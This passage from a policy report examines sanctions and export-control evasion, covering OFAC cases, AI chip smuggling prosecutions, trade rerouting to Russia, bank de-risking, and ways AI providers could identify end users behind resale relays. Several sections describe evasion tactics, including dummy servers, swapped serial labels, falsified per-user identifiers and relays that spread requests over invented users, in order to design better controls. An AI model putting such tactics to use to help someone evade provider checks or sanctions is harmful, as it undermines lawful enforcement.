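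OFAC's civil liability is often strict, but the Iran rule on sales through third countries applies only if the seller knew, or had "reason to know", that the goods were intended specifically for Iran. OFAC can show this with circumstantial evidence, such as past dealings or general knowledge of the industry. On its public website, Asra boasted of its success in Iran and listed only dealers in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from that site into a gallery labelled "Iran" on its own website, and OFAC recovered old versions of the gallery from the Internet Archive. A freight record from 2008 also showed a shipment from Epsilon directly to Asra's affiliate in Tehran.

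Judge Griffith, writing for the court, held that OFAC did not have to prove that any goods had reached Iran. The violation was complete when Epsilon shipped them with reason to know where Asra meant to send them. The court also rejected Epsilon's argument that it was not liable because its goods went into Asra's general inventory. It reasoned that a seller who has reason to know where goods are going can't avoid liability by passing them through a middleman's warehouse.

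The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments but not on the last five. Around the time of the last five, an Asra manager exchanged emails with Epsilon about a new shop in Dubai, complaining about a local competitor and worrying whether the products could stand the heat. The emails might have been a cover story, since Epsilon already knew OFAC was investigating, or Epsilon might have honestly believed them. OFAC had not explained why it dismissed them. Judge Silberman would have sent back all 39 findings because he thought OFAC had not made clear whether a violation required the goods to arrive in Iran. Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC’s Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* notes that the court returned the whole penalty calculation to OFAC.

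OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 25, 2014* (2014) now carries a note that the agency withdrew its original penalty against Epsilon. Epsilon settled for $1.5 million, stopped dealing with Asra and set up its first sanctions compliance programme, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for September 13, 2018* (2018).

The decision does not settle how the rule applies to intermediaries that also sell outside Iran, which are common. The evidence suggested that before 2012 Asra had sold *only* to Iran, and the court declined to decide whether it would be enough for a seller to know that a distributor dealt *mostly* with Iran. An American provider that supplied a relay advertising Claude to customers in Tehran would be in much the same position as Epsilon. A provider whose aggregator in Dubai has customers in 40 countries, a few of them in Iran, would have a much better defence unless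 it had more specific warnings. The rule does not cover sales to ordinary programmers in China, because no comparable US embargo bars services to them.

### Which records an AI provider would have

OFAC relied on records that the sellers already held or could easily have found. AI providers have similar records, but intermediaries can disguise some of them.

| Record | Case | Nearest record for an AI provider | How an intermediary weakens it |
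|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses of downloads | SAP | Network addresses of requests | The provider sees the relay's address or a household proxy |
| A partner's or distributor's website | SAP, Epsilon | A reseller's advertisements, language and currency | Hard to hide, because the reseller has to attract customers |
| Names, addresses and tax numbers in separate databases | Microsoft | Payment cards, registrations and metadata from many accounts | A relay can use a different identity for each account |
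| Warnings from staff and whistleblowers | SAP | Reports from staff, customers and rival sellers | May expose a reseller without identifying its customers |

If SAP's Iranian users had connected through a server in Dubai, the network address would have been much less useful, but the partners' websites and the whistleblowers would still have pointed to them. A provider can likewise search for sellers who advertise its model and buy access from them to learn which accounts they use, though it may find only the accounts at the end of the chain.

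OFAC treated SAP's failure to screen addresses as reckless because the audits had described the risk and how to fix it. An AI provider that stopped collecting location data to avoid learning where its users were might therefore be in a worse position than one that collected the data but missed some restricted users.

### Chip buyers who were not the end users

In several prosecutions over diverted chips, the sellers had made checks, but their buyers lied to them. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) finds the same route in four federal cases since 2025, with shell companies and false paperwork disguising the destination.

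In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China during a few weeks in spring 2025, but they give no figure for the full two years, though press accounts often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

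The manufacturer's compliance team asked who the end user was and inspected the buyer's warehouses. Prosecutors say the group gave the team false documents and filled the warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the dummies. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

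A warehouse inspection confirms only that something matches the paperwork on the day. A face check has the same weakness, since a recruited stranger can pass it. Nvidia says it can't see where its chips go once they leave authorised channels. A model provider, by contrast, can compare what a customer declared with how the account is used afterwards. For example, a customer that claims to be a software firm in Singapore but whose traffic follows the working day in Beijing might warrant further review.

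A second investigation produced guilty pleas from Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. More than $50 million to fund the scheme was wired from China. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else, told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or other unrestricted countries. Workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The bank transfers pointed to China much more clearly than the orders did, but a chip seller would not normally see how its customer raised the money.

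The most recent of these cases has not been tried. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) adds that he allegedly bought the servers through his company in 2023 and 2024.

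Companies have paid penalties when their own employees or subsidiaries were involved. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) reports a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which had sent chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. It also reports that Cadence, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $95 million. That figure covers only the Commerce Department's part, and in July 2025 the Justice Department put the combined total at more than $140 million. Cadence had sold to a front for a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager in China told colleagues to use the front's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Microsoft's screening, which missed Chinese names, might not have flagged the university.

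### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia supplied Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, but no court has ruled on the matter.

The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips four days after the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since four days is very little time to write detailed thresholds and exemptions. Huang seems to have returned soon afterwards. A personnel list published with Dennis's article dates the return to November 23, and PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American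 chip* (2026), from November 30, again calls Huang the chief executive.

If the suspicion about Megaspeed is right, the chips, unlike smuggled ones, could stay in Singapore with the company that bought them while the barred customer used them remotely from China. Counting real servers in the warehouse would not have revealed this use.

### When a bank's customer is another bank

Banks have unusually detailed rules for customers that are intermediaries. A bank in Kenya that wants to make dollar payments for its customers can open an account at an American bank, an arrangement called correspondent banking. The American bank sees the Kenyan bank's account and a stream of payments, much as an AI provider sees an aggregator's credential and a stream of requests. If the Kenyan bank lets a third bank use its account, the third bank has a nested account, and there is one more intermediary between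 the American bank and the person paying.

US rules don't generally require the American bank to identify the Kenyan bank's customers, as the Treasury and the banking regulators confirmed in a joint 2016 fact sheet. The American bank does have to understand the Kenyan bank's business and markets, assess the risk, and watch for payments that don't fit. For certain higher-risk foreign banks, it also has to find out whether other banks use the account and take reasonable steps to identify them.

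The US government can subpoena a foreign bank's records about its American account. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, the government can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days. Most banks that do international business need their dollar accounts, so the threat gives them a strong reason to know their customers. An AI provider could similarly threaten to close an aggregator's account, but a relay with thousands of disposable accounts has much less to lose.

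A case from 2014 shows how nesting can hide a barred party. Clearstream, a Luxembourg bank that holds securities for other institutions, pooled its customers' holdings in an account at a New York financial institution. The holdings included about $2.8 billion of securities that belonged to Iran's central bank. In 2008 Clearstream moved these securities on its own books from the central bank's account to a new account in the name of a European bank, but the central bank still owned them. OFAC concluded that Clearstream had reason to know this, and Clearstream paid about $152 million to settle.

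The New York institution saw one pooled account throughout, and OFAC acted against Clearstream, which kept the list of owners. The equivalent for pooled model access would be to penalise the aggregator or cloud company that knows its users, rather than the provider that sees only a shared credential. This works if the intermediary is within reach of American law or needs American business, as Clearstream did.

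### Actions against sellers of AI access

Microsoft, as the victim, brought the legal action closest to a relay case. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, built software that forwarded requests through those keys, and sold access to others with instructions for making harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on.

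In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft also said that the seizure led members of the group to blame one another, and that some of them emailed its lawyers. The lawsuit may therefore have produced evidence about the people involved that was not in the account records.

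Microsoft could sue for computer misuse because the keys were stolen, but that claim is weaker against a relay whose account holders have agreed to lend their accounts. Even a successful lawsuit may achieve little against an operator in Shenzhen with no assets abroad.

As of early December 2026, no US prosecution of an AI relay operator for reselling model access appears to be public, though sealed charges may exist. Sellers of relayed access have therefore had little reason so far to fear American courts. In China, a Shanghai operator called "Guapi" has been detained, but published accounts mention no formal charge.

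### Evasion that nobody reports

These cases are a poor guide to how often evasion succeeds. The SAP and Microsoft violations are known because the companies investigated and reported themselves, and OFAC began looking at Epsilon after learning of one shipment to an address in Tehran. A company that never investigated its resellers' sales, and whose distributors never sent anything directly to a sanctioned country, might not appear in these records. Ten published settlements could therefore be most of the violations or a tiny share.

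The known cases show that evasion can last for years. SAP's violations continued for more than seven years and Microsoft's for almost seven, even though both companies had compliance staff. But long-running schemes have more chances to be discovered, so these durations may not be typical.

The missing detection rate matters for deterrence. Microsoft's penalty was about 27% of the value of its prohibited sales. If authorities discovered one such seller in ten (an illustrative figure), the average penalty would be less than 3% of those sales. The cost of new controls and the risk of prosecution would add to that, but a reseller with no reputation to protect may not worry about either.

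## What trade and banking data show about diversion

Trade statistics can reveal more evasion than court cases, which cover only what somebody discovered. Customs officers record goods whether or not anyone is investigating them, and a false declaration in one country may not match the records in another. Economists have used such data to estimate how much blocked trade is rerouted through intermediaries and what makes intermediaries stop handling it. The best evidence concerns AI chips sent to China and Western goods sent to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

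### Estimates of smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the most recent full estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. H100-equivalents, also used in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, are calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so one newer chip can count as more than one.

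Juniewicz estimated the total smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, cases alleged in indictments and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Juniewicz lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

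The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Juniewicz assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. As an illustration, if 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases actually reached China, the total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%.

Two cases also make up about 90% of the alleged total: the servers in the Super Micro prosecution and the chips reported missing from Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. The Megaspeed evidence is disputed (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in late 2025, but later said it had located substantially all of them. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having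 Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Juniewicz's model already allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China, which is another reason for the wide range.

The number of sellers is just as uncertain. For 2024, Juniewicz assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these ranges gives a total of anywhere from under 8,000 to 1.8 million chips. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is so wide because multiplying two uncertain figures compounds their uncertainty.

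Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The table counts physical chips, not H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Not estimated |
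| ChinaTalk | Starts from the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) |
| Juniewicz | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Juniewicz modelled the Chinese sellers much as CNAS had, and CNAS and Juniewicz both rely on many of the same news reports. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it warned that sellers' claims about their stock were probably unreliable.

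Customs data provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smugglers have more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, since selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion, the size of the gap, would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of Juniewicz's median estimate. Some of the gap may be ordinary servers, or goods that passed through a Malaysian port without being counted as exports. Still, this one route could plausibly account for a substantial part of the total.

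These estimates exclude chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nvidia might be able to narrow the range, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave Congress no count of diverted chips in December 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

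### Chips named in Chinese contracts

For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted purchases in Chinese procurement contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. Universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale.

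The true number is almost certainly higher. The review covers half a year and counts only chips that a document names, so it misses any that a contract describes as part of a server. It also covers public institutions, not the private companies that train China's largest models, which have no general duty to publish their contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS (2026) found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Both counts are too small to rule out any of the estimates in the table.

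The 56 chips are a minimum count of purchases, but some of them may not have been smuggled. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until 2022, and the A800, a version made for the Chinese market, until 2023, so a 2025 contract could include older chips that were imported legally. In addition, one of C4ADS's published examples, for two A800s and ten gaming cards at Shanghai Maritime University, was a tender that had not yet been awarded.

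Costello (2026) reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms. The records involved a network of 374 companies. Costello concluded that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military from obtaining the chips. Purchase records can prove that buyers still obtain restricted goods, but to estimate how much trade a control prevents, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The sanctions on Russia give them a way to make that comparison.

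### How trade with Russia was rerouted

Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies monthly exports from the EU and Britain between 2017 and 2023. Exports to a country like Armenia could have risen just because its economy was growing, so the paper makes three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and other goods, and these three countries and the rest of the world.

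Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise by 60% and exports of other goods by 25%, while both rise by 5% elsewhere. A boom in Armenia should raise exports of both, so the extra 35 percentage points suggest rerouting. In the real data, exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by an extra 20% to 45%. Sanctioned and other goods had followed similar trends before the war, which makes other explanations less likely.

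Many of the goods never reached their declared destination. A truck going from Germany to Kazakhstan can drive through Russia and unload there. Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports that European countries reported with the imports that the three countries reported. About half of the abnormal exports in 2022 and 2023 were missing from the importers' records, a gap of more than $2 billion a year.

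The new routes took two to four months to form. Extra exports to the neighbours appeared in April 2022, the month after most of the sanctions took effect, and grew until the end of the summer.

Even so, the rise in exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours was only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. But the figure varied widely between products, and Chupilkin and colleagues found hundreds of product categories in which the neighbours replaced a large share of the lost trade. The average is therefore a poor guide to how easily a weapons factory can get one of those products.

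A separate study by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) used the trademarks named in Russian import records to distinguish Western products sold by traders in neutral countries from Chinese products that replaced them. Traders in neutral countries made up for about 20% of the lost Western trade, and industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from neutral brands made up for another 23% to 39%. Replacing Western products therefore mattered at least as much as finding new ways to buy them. These shares can't be added to the 10% for the three neighbours, because the two studies use different data and measure different losses.

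Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, calculate that the banned exports had made up 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value. After the war began, Russian imports of the sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%. Some of the remaining trade was legal, because the EU let companies finish some existing contracts and many product categories include both banned and permitted goods.

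### What evasion costs the buyer

Buyers who get around a control usually pay more. *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study by Korhonen and Simola, found that the prices Russia paid for sanctioned goods rose even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. Controlled goods from 14 countries cost 75% more on average in 2024 than in 2021, while the prices of other goods did not change, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

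Fortune (2025) reports that the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% over the same period. It also reports a 9% rise for goods from other countries, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 75% and may instead be the rise in what China charged its other customers. Turkey charged Russian importers 25% to 55% more for sanctioned goods than it charged other markets, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026).

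Price rises can make a control look weaker than it is. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% but the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02). Someone looking only at the dollar figures would wrongly conclude that Russia was getting many more bearings from China.

The gap between what Russia and other importers pay seems to be growing. The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks "common high-priority" goods, the items Western governments consider most useful to Russian weapons makers. KSE Institute (2026) divides the price Russia pays for each good by the price all other importers pay. In *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report that the premium Russia pays China keeps rising. The average premium is weighted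 by quantity, so small parts bought by the million affect it far more than a few expensive machines do. It could also rise if Russia began buying better versions of the same goods.

Sellers charge a markup to cover their risk and the cost of the indirect route, but they may also charge more because the buyer has few alternatives. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that Chinese conduct was sometimes "outright robbery". Whatever the reason for the markup, Russia gets less for its money. Smuggled AI chips also carry a markup. Juniewicz finds that they may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

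### Putting pressure on intermediaries

The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and of many industrial goods that June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the extra exports to Russia's neighbours began to shrink in March 2023. For dual-use goods, the amount lost in transit also fell relative to other goods, which suggests that the rule had some effect. But Western governments were also threatening intermediaries more often during those months, so the rule may not explain the whole decline. The rerouted trade was still substantial at the end of the year.

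Banks may be a better point of pressure. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of goods that usually depend on trade finance, such as a bank's guarantee that the seller will be paid. A trader can set up a company in Bishkek in a few days, but finding a bank willing to guarantee payment for its shipments is harder.

In December 2023 the United States tried to use this weakness when President Biden signed an order letting the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the dollar system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Such penalties on third-country firms that deal with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions. Banks reacted to the threat long before the Treasury first carried it out, against a Kyrgyz bank in January 2025. China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, and Turkey's were down by about a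 third in the first quarter.

China's drop did not last, and its exports to Russia for the whole of 2024 were about 4% higher than in 2023. Traders had moved payments to small regional banks with little dollar business, and to agents who charged a commission. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* cites a report that shipments of some high-priority goods from Central Asia to Russia rose again in 2025. These figures are weaker evidence than the trade studies, because they have no comparison group and the totals include cars and clothes as well as electronics. They are consistent with a threat that disrupted payments for some months and then just made them more expensive.

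The United States has also targeted the addresses where shell companies register. In Hong Kong, firms called company secretaries set up companies for clients and often lend them an address. In 2024 BIS began to require a licence for sending any item it controls to certain addresses. More than 1,400 companies and other entities used the sixteen addresses listed that year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*. Each listing therefore covered almost 90 of them on average, and would also cover any new shell company at the same address.

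One company secretary that had served suppliers to both Iran and Russia moved to another building about a month after BIS listed its office in June 2024. Another left its room in January 2025, nine months before BIS listed that room. But the same firm resigned from two clients about a month after the Treasury sanctioned each of them, so the pressure had some effect. The Wisconsin Project gives no figures for trade before and after the listings. US officials had reported double-digit percentage falls in shipments of high-priority goods from China and Hong Kong to Russia in the first five months of 2024, but those months came before the June listing, so the falls can't be evidence of its effect.

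### Honest customers cut off

A bank that faces a large penalty for one bad customer and earns little from the good ones may drop them all, which bankers call de-risking. The number of active correspondent banks, which make payments for other banks, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities and three quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships. Banks closed accounts partly because they feared penalties and partly because some accounts made too little money to justify the cost of checking them.

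The people affected often have no connection to any crime. In February 2015 a Californian bank closed the accounts of companies that sent money from the United States to Somalia. The bank had handled an estimated 60% to 80% of that money. Many families in Somalia relied on relatives abroad for food and school fees. A 2017 survey found that about two thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, including delayed transfers and closed accounts.

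The threat of December 2023 had similar effects. In mid-2024 a manager at a Russian payment agency claimed that 98% of Chinese banks were refusing direct yuan payments from Russia. His agency sold a way around the problem, so the number may be inflated, but ordinary importers also complained of rejected and delayed payments. Listing an address also burdens honest companies, though on a smaller scale, because those in the same building need a licence too.

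AI providers have even less reason to keep a doubtful customer who pays $20 a month, so strict liability could well lead them to do the same. Officials who measured success only by the number of barred users removed would not notice this harm.

### What carries over to model access

Chips are scarce, but a buyer in China who gets one can keep it for years, and Nvidia can't take it back. Relayed model access is much easier to supply, since one account can serve dozens of people and anyone can copy an answer for free. But each new answer has to come from the provider's servers, so the provider can still refuse further requests after failing to stop earlier ones. Catching diversion late is therefore more useful for model access than for chips, unless a laboratory has already collected the answers it wanted.

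The price evidence applies only partly to relays. A markup on chips or bearings roughly indicates how much trouble the control causes. Relays sell at a discount for reasons that include shared subscriptions and fraud, so their low prices don't prove that Anthropic's restrictions cause them no trouble. The useful measure is how much a relay's price for the genuine model changes after the provider tightens a check. Measuring this would require regular testing, because a relay can hide a price rise by switching to a cheaper model.

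Relays can probably adapt to enforcement faster than smugglers can. New trade routes took months, and a company secretary took about a month to move, but a relay can rent a new server within minutes. A measure that works against smugglers for half a year might work against relays for only a day if they can easily replace whatever it blocks. Trade finance is the more encouraging precedent because the intermediary needed something that few suppliers would provide.

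The estimate that Russia's neighbours replaced 10% of lost trade should not be applied to AI models. Machinery has to travel by road, and some of it needs servicing by the manufacturer. A request for help with code has neither constraint, so the share that returns through intermediaries could be much higher. The finding that Russian factories replaced many Western goods with Chinese brands seems more likely to apply, because a programmer who loses Claude can use Kimi or Qwen. Even if the restriction blocks every relay, such a user loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

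Providers could borrow the trade economists' method. A company that bars a country from one model but not another can check whether use of the barred model then rises unusually fast in neighbouring markets. It could also measure its own detection rate, which Juniewicz could not do, by buying access from a sample of relays, finding the accounts that carried its test requests, and counting how many its monitors had already flagged. The result would apply only to relays the company could find and buy from, but it would be better evidence than an analogy with tax evasion.

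Chip exporters are trying to gain some of the visibility that model providers already have. CNAS recommends software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly favour such checks. But a company in Hangzhou may still be using a chip verified to be in Malaysia, just as someone in Shenzhen may be using an account verified in Singapore.

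## Designs that identify the end user

An account verified in Singapore can serve someone in Shenzhen because the person using it may not be the person the provider checked. Providers can narrow this gap by checking people again later, asking intermediaries to label each user's requests, tying an account to a physical device, or offering their most dangerous models only to vetted customers. Cryptographers have also designed credentials that would let a customer prove one relevant fact, such as living in a permitted country, without giving a name.

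### Identity checks

Anthropic checks photo IDs and selfies at a single point in time. Someone acting for a business must provide their own ID and the company's details. Anthropic allows several attempts because honest people fail over blurry photos and expired documents. It reviews cases where someone still can't pass.

A check like this should stop a fraudster who has only a picture of somebody else's passport, but not a person whom a relay pays to complete it, or a thief who takes over an account after the check. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. If 1% worked, a buyer would have 200,000 accounts without recruiting anyone.

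If a perfect sign-up check had required a different recruit for each of the roughly 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, a buyer paying the $30 or so that traders charged for Worldcoin iris scans would have spent about $750,000. That is about 2.6 cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. The price would probably rise if someone tried to hire that many people at once, but a large company could afford several times as much.

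Checking on suspicion works better against stolen accounts, because the thief can't produce the owner's face. It also forces a relay to keep in touch with its recruits, who can ask for more money each time. However, the provider first has to notice something odd. Random checks are a poor substitute when accounts don't last long. If a provider checked a random 10% of accounts each month, an account that lasted ten days would have about a 3% chance of being checked.

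Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that Anthropic has not specified which uses trigger its check. This makes it harder for relays to prepare, but honest customers can't prepare either, so a software firm may face a check in the middle of a project.

### Identifiers from platforms and aggregators

An intermediary can also attach an identifier to each request so the provider can tell which requests came from the same person. The identifier doesn't have to contain a name. It is usually a hash, a scrambled value that is always the same for the same input but hard to turn back into the original.

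Honestly reported identifiers would undo the dilution in the earlier example of a 50-person account, because the provider could group requests by identifier and see the bad user's 20% flag rate.

OpenAI recommends that customers supply an identifier for each end user but doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that if a customer's requests repeatedly look high-risk, OpenAI sends a warning and may later cut off the whole organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days. If the customer supplies identifiers, OpenAI can instead delay one person's answers while it runs more checks, or block only that person. It currently uses such blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The customer has to stop a blocked person from opening another account, and OpenAI can't yet reverse a block on a single identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to fix.

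Anthropic's API has an optional field for the same purpose. RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Metadata* says Anthropic may use the identifier in this field to help detect abuse, and tells developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Identifiers can pass through more than one intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and does so for Claude even when it runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. When a provider requires a user identity, the aggregator OpenRouter combines the developer's identifier with its own information and sends on only a hash. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that if a developer sends no identifier, all of that developer's users look like one user to the provider, and a block triggered by one can affect them all. An honest developer therefore has a good commercial reason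 to send identifiers.

A dishonest intermediary can falsify the identifiers it sends. It might give all its customers the same identifier, or create a new one for every request so that blocking an identifier has no effect. A provider may notice a "user" who is active around the clock, or thousands of users who each send one request and never return. A relay that invented 50 regular users and divided its customers' requests among them would be much harder to detect, because its traffic would look like that of an ordinary app.

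Even an honest intermediary may not know who its users are. For people who haven't signed in, Vercel tells developers to send an identifier for the session, so a blocked visitor may be able to get a new one by starting a new session. And if two apps each hash their own internal user numbers, the provider can't tell when someone it blocked on one app has moved to the other.

Anthropic is testing a more detailed interface, in which a platform registers its customers and attaches a profile to each customer's requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* distinguishes individual users of a product from companies to which the platform resells Claude. A profile can include a country, a company name, the date the customer joined, and a hash of their email address. Anthropic would need this information to apply its country list and ownership test to a reseller's customers. If platforms hashed email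 addresses the same way, Anthropic could also recognise a person who uses several of them.

But all of those details are optional, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company doesn't verify them. A reseller with a customer in Shenzhen can enter "Singapore" or leave the country blank.

A more promising feature of the same interface lets a platform create a link that sends its customer to a verification portal. The customer's profile then shows whether Anthropic has granted special permissions, for instance for cybersecurity work. Anthropic no longer has to take the reseller's word for who the customer is, but it still relies on the reseller to attach the right profile to each request. A dishonest reseller could attach a verified customer's profile to someone else's request. Anthropic could look for resellers who do this carelessly by buying access under two test names and checking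 which profiles arrive with the requests.

Identifying the end user takes little technical work, since the developer adds one field to each request. The bigger obstacle may be commercial, because a reseller that registers all its customers is giving its customer list to a company that also sells to such customers directly.

### Credentials tied to a device

Most API keys are bearer credentials, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it. The sample code in OpenAI's *Safety checks* sends a key of this kind. A thief who copies the key can use it from any computer until the owner or OpenAI cancels it.

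Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out an internet standard, RFC 9449, that makes a copied credential useless by itself. It extends OAuth, a widely used system in which a server gives a program a temporary token instead of the user's password. It works as follows:

1. The customer's program creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't create them.
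2. The program signs its request for a token, and the server issues a token tied to that public key.
3. For each later request, the program signs a new proof containing the web address it is contacting, the type of request, the time, an identifier it hasn't used before, and a hash of the token.
4. The server checks the signature and the details, and refuses the request if anything doesn't match.

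Someone who steals only the token can't make the proof. If the private key is in a chip that won't release it, the thief can't copy the key either. Malicious software on the customer's computer is harder to stop, because it can use the chip to sign proofs. It could also sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A server can block proofs made in advance by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server issued.

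Fett and colleagues designed the standard to prevent theft. It wouldn't stop a willing reseller, who has the private key and can sign every customer's request. The proof doesn't cover the prompt, but covering it wouldn't help, since the reseller would sign that too.

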